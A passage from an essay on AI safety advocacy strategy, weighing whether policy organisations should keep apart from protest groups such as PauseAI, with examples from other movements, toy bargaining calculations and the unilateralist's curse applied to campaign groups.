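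The election results are just as hard to interpret. All 11 candidates that two populist committees opposed lost, but committees often target candidates who are already vulnerable. Voters also sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. Those voters may have been worried about their electricity bills, so a senator can conclude from these results that opposing AI companies is popular, but not that his voters fear superintelligence.

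## How separate should policy organisations and independent campaigners be?

A policy institute can decide whether to share donors, plans or public statements with hunger strikers, though it can't control what a senator hears about the strike. Anton Leicht thinks policy organisations should keep away from popular campaigns and that donors should not fund those campaigns. PauseAI thinks the two need each other. Much of the disagreement is about whether outsiders can tell the two kinds of group apart.

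### Leicht's case against building a movement

Leicht published *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* in September 2025, about two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out. He objected to donors and organisers trying to turn voters' worry about AI into a movement, but not to the worry itself.

Leicht accepts that activists can help moderates, but only if people see the moderates as clearly distinct. The American fracking experiment, in which the two groups had once been a single group, fits this. But looking distinct isn't always necessary. Earth First! and the Oregon council sued together and won, because the judge had to decide whether the Forest Service had obeyed the law, not whether the plaintiffs were respectable. Looking distinct matters most when the audience, such as a senator's staff, is deciding whom to trust.

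Leicht doubts that AI safety groups can look distinct from one another. Few people know the field well, so a march may be the first thing they hear about it. Protesters and policy institutes may also share donors. He wrote that senior officials were already tracking those donors' money and dismissing advice they could trace to it. He adds that the whole field suffered from the downfall of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who had funded some of it.

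Holly Elmore of PauseAI US answered this worry in 2023 with an example from animal welfare. The Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, celebrated the meat company Tyson Foods' investment in a start-up while the Humane League was campaigning against Tyson on social media. In her experience, radical vegans made it easier for "the reasonable ones" to get into institutions. A reader replied that people were less willing to listen to him about animals after other vegans had shouted at them. Both could be right, because a meat company deals with these groups for years and learns to tell them apart, while someone at a dinner party may not.

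Even people inside AI safety find it hard to treat some groups as separate. PauseAI said in its 2026 funding appeal that it and PauseAI US have different leaders. A reader replied that the public would credit or blame each group for what the other did unless one changed its name. Another commenter complained that Elmore's public criticism of him and others was personal and unfair, and made it hard to work with either group. Someone else thought it was probably useful to have a person who confronted people so directly.

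### Does sponsored support discredit real support?

Leicht also thinks a sponsored movement would damage the public support that AI regulation already has. A legislator who hears from 5,000 campaigners cares about them mainly as a sign that many other voters quietly agree, and less for their own votes. He will stop seeing them that way if he learns that donors paid to recruit them.

For example, suppose a senator receives 100 letters that people wrote unprompted, and he assumes that each stands for 50 voters who agree but didn't write. He concludes that 5,000 voters care. A campaign group then prompts another 400 letters, each of which stands for only five voters. What he concludes now depends on whether he can tell the letters apart:

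If he can: 100 × 50 + 400 × 5 = 7,000

If he treats them all as campaign letters: 500 × 5 = 2,500

In the second case, the campaign has halved the support he sees, although no voter has changed sides. Leicht thinks a similar effect could have saved the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, because the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed the calls to senators as the work of AI safety donors.

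Hiding the sponsor would make this worse. In an experiment, Lock and Seele studied astroturfing, in which lobbyists sponsor a group that pretends to be a grassroots movement. Participants thought an organisation that astroturfed was barely trustworthy or authentic. A campaign that publishes its donors isn't astroturfing, although its opponents may still say it is.

PauseAI's own figures suggest that it doesn't pay people to turn out. It says it has operated on less than $600,000 since 2023 and has groups in more than 15 countries, or at most about $13,000 per country per year. The total excludes PauseAI US, and a small budget doesn't prove that support is spontaneous, since one paid organiser can prompt hundreds of letters.

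PauseAI argues that legislators who already agree with it can't act without voters behind them. It says that Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian MEP, agreed with its position at its conference in the European Parliament but asked for more public support. That is one politician at the group's own event, and politicians often ask their allies to do more. But Theda Skocpol gave a similar explanation for the failure of the American climate bill.

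Governments sometimes act without pressure from a movement. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, although no mass campaign had demanded it. The models were available again on 1 July. When a reader raised the case, PauseAI conceded that "policymakers never move without public pressure" would be too strong a claim, but argued that what one executive does overnight without popular support, another can undo just as quickly.

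### Can a movement change its mind?

Leicht's last main objection is that the right policy keeps changing and a movement can't keep up. People join for a specific demand, and may feel betrayed if the leaders drop it. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, which lets them move from seat belts to speed limits while keeping the same aim. AI campaigners have no such guide, because nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. He expects people with more popular grievances, such as lost jobs or dislike of technology companies, to take over the movement.

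Elmore says campaigners should tell politicians what a law is for and leave the details to others. PauseAI also leaves most drafting to policy organisations, and says it would support a better way to prevent catastrophe than a pause if one appeared. But it also says a movement needs one clear demand, and Leicht thinks this would make switching difficult. A simple demand may at least last longer than a technical one. "Pause until it is safe" means the same today as it did in 2023, whereas PauseAI's proposed limit at the level of GPT-4 is a much bigger demand than it used to be.

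There is some evidence of the drift Leicht predicted. A PauseAI organiser in Australia estimates that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other problems with AI, though he says the group keeps its message to politicians focused on extinction. An attendee at the London march in February complained that PauseAI's own speaker had not mentioned extinction.

Since Leicht wrote, public anger at AI companies has grown for reasons, such as data centres, that have little to do with AI safety donors. Policy organisations therefore have to coexist with some kind of popular movement whether or not anyone in AI safety builds one. A member of CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, made this point when defending PauseAI, and credited its French branch with publicly challenging a prominent sceptic in a way that an organisation like his own would have found difficult.

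### Separate donors or shared ones?

Leicht wants AI safety donors to dissociate themselves clearly from efforts to build a movement, so that the policy organisations they fund don't share the blame for a protest. Separate donors would also protect policy organisations' funding. A donor who funds both policy organisations and campaigners might be so embarrassed by a blockade that they leave the field altogether, and a policy organisation would then lose its grant over something it did not do.

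But separation can leave campaigners without money. In June 2026 PauseAI said it would run out of money in October, though it soon reported a donation that would fund it for another two months. Some donors risk less reputational damage by funding campaigners. Future of Life Institute openly campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, so officials learn little new about it from its grant to PauseAI US. They might be more surprised if a foundation that mainly funds technical research also funded a protest group.

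A moderate group may also be tempted to fund campaigners in secret. In David Baron's example, PrivacyPlus gave $10 to the confrontational group Stryker, and the companies' offers rose from $50 to $65, leaving PrivacyPlus $5 better off. But suppose PrivacyPlus would lose the whole deal if anyone found out, and the chance of that is q. The gift is worthwhile only if:

(1 − q) × 65 − 10 > 50, so q < 5/65 ≈ 8%

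American charities have to list most of their larger grants in public tax filings, so few secret gifts would be safe from discovery. If a policy organisation and a protest group share a donor, they are better off disclosing this themselves than waiting for an opponent to find it.

### Silence or disavowal?

Deana Rohlinger found that moderate anti-abortion groups had to distance themselves from allies who used violence. In *Dilemmas, choices, and consequences*, the introduction to her later book, she describes two ways the National Right to Life Committee, the largest anti-abortion group in the United States, did this.

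In July 1994 Paul Hill shot and killed a doctor and his bodyguard at a clinic in Pensacola, Florida. The committee's president, Wanda Franz, quickly said that people who justified such killings were "very much on the fringe" of the movement. The committee also ran a long campaign to counter the impression that its side was violent. It compared itself to Martin Luther King's SCLC, and the violent activists to the Black Panthers.

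When Florida executed Hill in 2003, the committee did not appear in any of more than 100 news stories and editorials. Journalists respected it and would probably have quoted it, so Rohlinger concludes that it chose not to comment. A comment would have reminded readers that Hill had claimed to belong to the same movement.

Another advantage of silence is that different people can interpret it differently. A legislator may take it as disapproval, while a supporter who sympathises with the radicals may take it as tact. The committee found that ignoring some of its radical allies helped it financially and politically. It couldn't ignore them when they advocated violence, or when they attacked the committee to win members and money.

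Disavowal can also help moderates when nobody has been violent. In *Are You One of Those Women?* (2015), Holly McCammon, Erin Bergner and Sandra Arch concluded that open quarrels between groups in the Texas women's movement helped them achieve important political goals in their campaign for an amendment guaranteeing equal legal rights.

A disavowal can weaken the pressure on companies, depending on what the moderates reject. In the earlier bargaining example, a safety rule would cost the company $50 million and a ban $100 million, and a deal with moderates would halve the threat of a ban. Suppose the moderates can keep their standing only by disavowing the campaigners. If they reject the ban itself, some legislators will lose interest in it, and its chance of passing will fall to 4%.

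| What the moderates do | Chance of the safety rule | Chance of a ban | Most the company will concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent and lose standing | 5% | 10% | $7.5 million |
| Reject the campaigners' aim | 20% | 4% | $12 million |
| Reject only their tactics | 20% | 10% | $15 million |

Moderates are better off rejecting a radical group's tactics, or both its tactics and its aims, than losing their standing, but rejecting only the tactics preserves the threat to companies. It should also be enough for most of the public, since Simpson and colleagues found that a radical group's tactics affected how people saw moderate groups in the same movement more than its aims did. Officials may want to know about aims too. A policy adviser who thinks a ban would be a mistake should say so when a senator asks, even if her answer makes companies less nervous.

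Silence is the better choice when few people have heard of an incident or nobody connects it with the moderates. After a serious act of violence, moderates leave opponents less to exploit if they issue a short statement that condemns it and truthfully describes any links between the groups, as PauseAI did after Sam Kirchner disappeared.

### Is secret coordination honest?

Policy organisations and campaigners can coordinate without misleading anyone about what they believe. For example, if a protest group tells an institute the date of a march, the institute can avoid holding a briefing for legislators that morning. Similarly, ACT UP's members discussed warning Anthony Fauci over dinner about their demonstration at his agency.

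Staging a quarrel predictably misleads people, which makes it lying by Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour's test. Dave Foreman of Earth First! asked Andy Kerr whether he wanted to be damned or praised, offering to say whichever would help Kerr most. If Kerr had asked to be damned, people in Oregon might have thought him more moderate than he was.

Secret coordination can also make evidence look stronger than it is. In the earlier example, the legislator thought there was a 20% chance of high risk, and one adviser's warning raised it to 45%. A second warning from an adviser who had reached the same conclusion independently would raise it to about 74%. But if the two had secretly agreed to give the same warning whatever the second adviser found, the estimate should stay at 45%. The legislator needs to know whether the advisers coordinated, but he doesn't need to see their private messages.

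Some privacy is compatible with this. The Future of Life Institute held a meeting in New Orleans in January 2026 for around 90 political, religious and community leaders. The guests did not know who else was coming until they entered the room, according to Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), a reprinted news report. They included church leaders, union representatives, supporters of Donald Trump and people who had urged Bernie Sanders to run for president. Some might have stayed away if their own supporters had seen the guest list first.

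The organisers revealed the meeting about five weeks later, when they published the resulting statement. The Future of Life Institute's agenda, *Keep The Future Human* (2026), says the institute wrote the preamble itself. A legislator can therefore see who brought the signatories together and decide how much weight to give their agreement.

Confidential talks can still damage trust within a movement. Matthew Myers lost the trust of many local anti-tobacco campaigners when they learned that he had been negotiating without them. A policy organisation that meets campaigners privately can reduce this risk by telling its own staff and board about the meetings, and by never denying them if a journalist asks.

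### Signing the same statement

The New Orleans meeting produced *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which sets out shared principles for keeping people in charge of AI. Hardin (2026) announced it for the Future of Life Institute on 4 March in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*. The 42 organisations shown at the top of the declaration's website include PauseAI and ControlAI, as well as Fathom and the Alliance for Secure AI, which both deal with Congress on the details of legislation.

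The Declaration ties PauseAI and policy organisations together less closely than a statement signed only by PauseAI and a policy institute would, because its signatories also include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. That range would make it harder for a senator to dismiss the Declaration as the work of protesters. Fathom was still publicly supporting the FRONTIER Act months later, so signing beside PauseAI did not push it out of the debate, though it is not known whether Fathom lost any meetings.

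The Declaration also partly follows Leicht's advice. He recommends narrow groups that speak for a particular constituency, and praises Encode for combining its identity as a youth organisation with work on laws against child sexual abuse material. Unions and churches are similar constituencies, but appealing to them all requires a broader message. The institute's preamble begins with machines replacing people as creators, carers and companions, and then in most jobs. Signatories can agree on that without agreeing that AI might kill everyone. But the Declaration also calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports it, so ControlAI can cite the signatures as support for such a ban.

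Groups can choose which statements to sign together. A policy organisation might join 40 others in signing a declaration of principles but refuse to sign a demand for a particular bill alongside a group that is blockading a company. Neither METR nor Stop AI is among the organisations listed at the top of the Declaration's website. This suits METR, an evaluator that needs companies to see it as neutral.

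### The risk from a single group

Even if most campaigners are careful, a single one can harm the rest. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study situations in which any one of several well-meaning people can act alone. In one of their examples, 20 countries consider cooling the planet by releasing particles into the air. Nineteen decide that it would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead. In effect, the most optimistic person makes the decision, so harmful actions happen too often even when nobody is selfish.

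They call this the unilateralist's curse. If each of N groups has a probability p of wrongly deciding to act, the probability that at least one does so is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose there are 20 independent campaign groups, and each has a 5% chance this year of doing something that damages the whole field, such as publishing a false accusation or injuring a guard. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

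1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Each group can truthfully say that it will probably cause no trouble, yet it is more likely than not that at least one of them will. The formula assumes that the groups make mistakes independently. If they all followed the same leader, they would tend to make mistakes together, so bad years would be less frequent but more damaging.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. The groups can share their information before anyone acts. A group that is about to act can treat the others' restraint as evidence that it has overestimated the benefits. In a version of the paper's model with four groups, each should act only if the benefit looks fairly large, because a group that sees a small benefit when the others see none has probably made a mistake. Finally, the groups can agree to accept a majority vote, even if some still think the majority is wrong.

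A vote would also have stopped some people who were right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly favour conformity, though they suggest that people may remember the successes of those who acted alone better than their failures. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this admission to defend acting alone. Whoever leaked Anthropic's draft bill is an example from AI safety.

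The formula also applies to useful acts. If each of the 20 groups has a 5% chance of publishing an important truth that the others would rather keep quiet, there is also a 64% chance that the public hears at least one. A majority vote would prevent nearly all the damage but also nearly all the disclosures. Independent groups are valuable largely because of such disclosures, so safeguards should restrict violence and falsehood without restricting opinions.

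Campaign groups can reduce the risk of violence by adopting rules against it. PauseAI has a code of conduct and promises to break publicly with anyone who advocates violence. It also licenses its name to local groups, and the central organisation can withdraw the licence. Such rules don't remove the risk, however. Stop AI was already committed to nonviolence when OpenAI locked down its offices over an alleged threat in 2025.

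As another safeguard, a group that plans to accuse a company of breaking a promise can first ask someone outside the group to check the accusation against the documents. The reviewer should comment only on accuracy, not tone, since a policy organisation worried about losing meetings might otherwise use the check to soften every accusation. Groups can also tell one another about planned actions, without giving anyone a veto, so that others can point out dangers the organisers have missed.

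If safeguards like these cut each group's chance of a damaging act from 5% to 1%, the chance of at least one such act among the 20 groups falls from 64% to 18%. If five of the groups refuse the safeguards, the chance is still 33%. Those five would account for most of the remaining risk, and the groups most willing to act alone are probably the least willing to accept safeguards.
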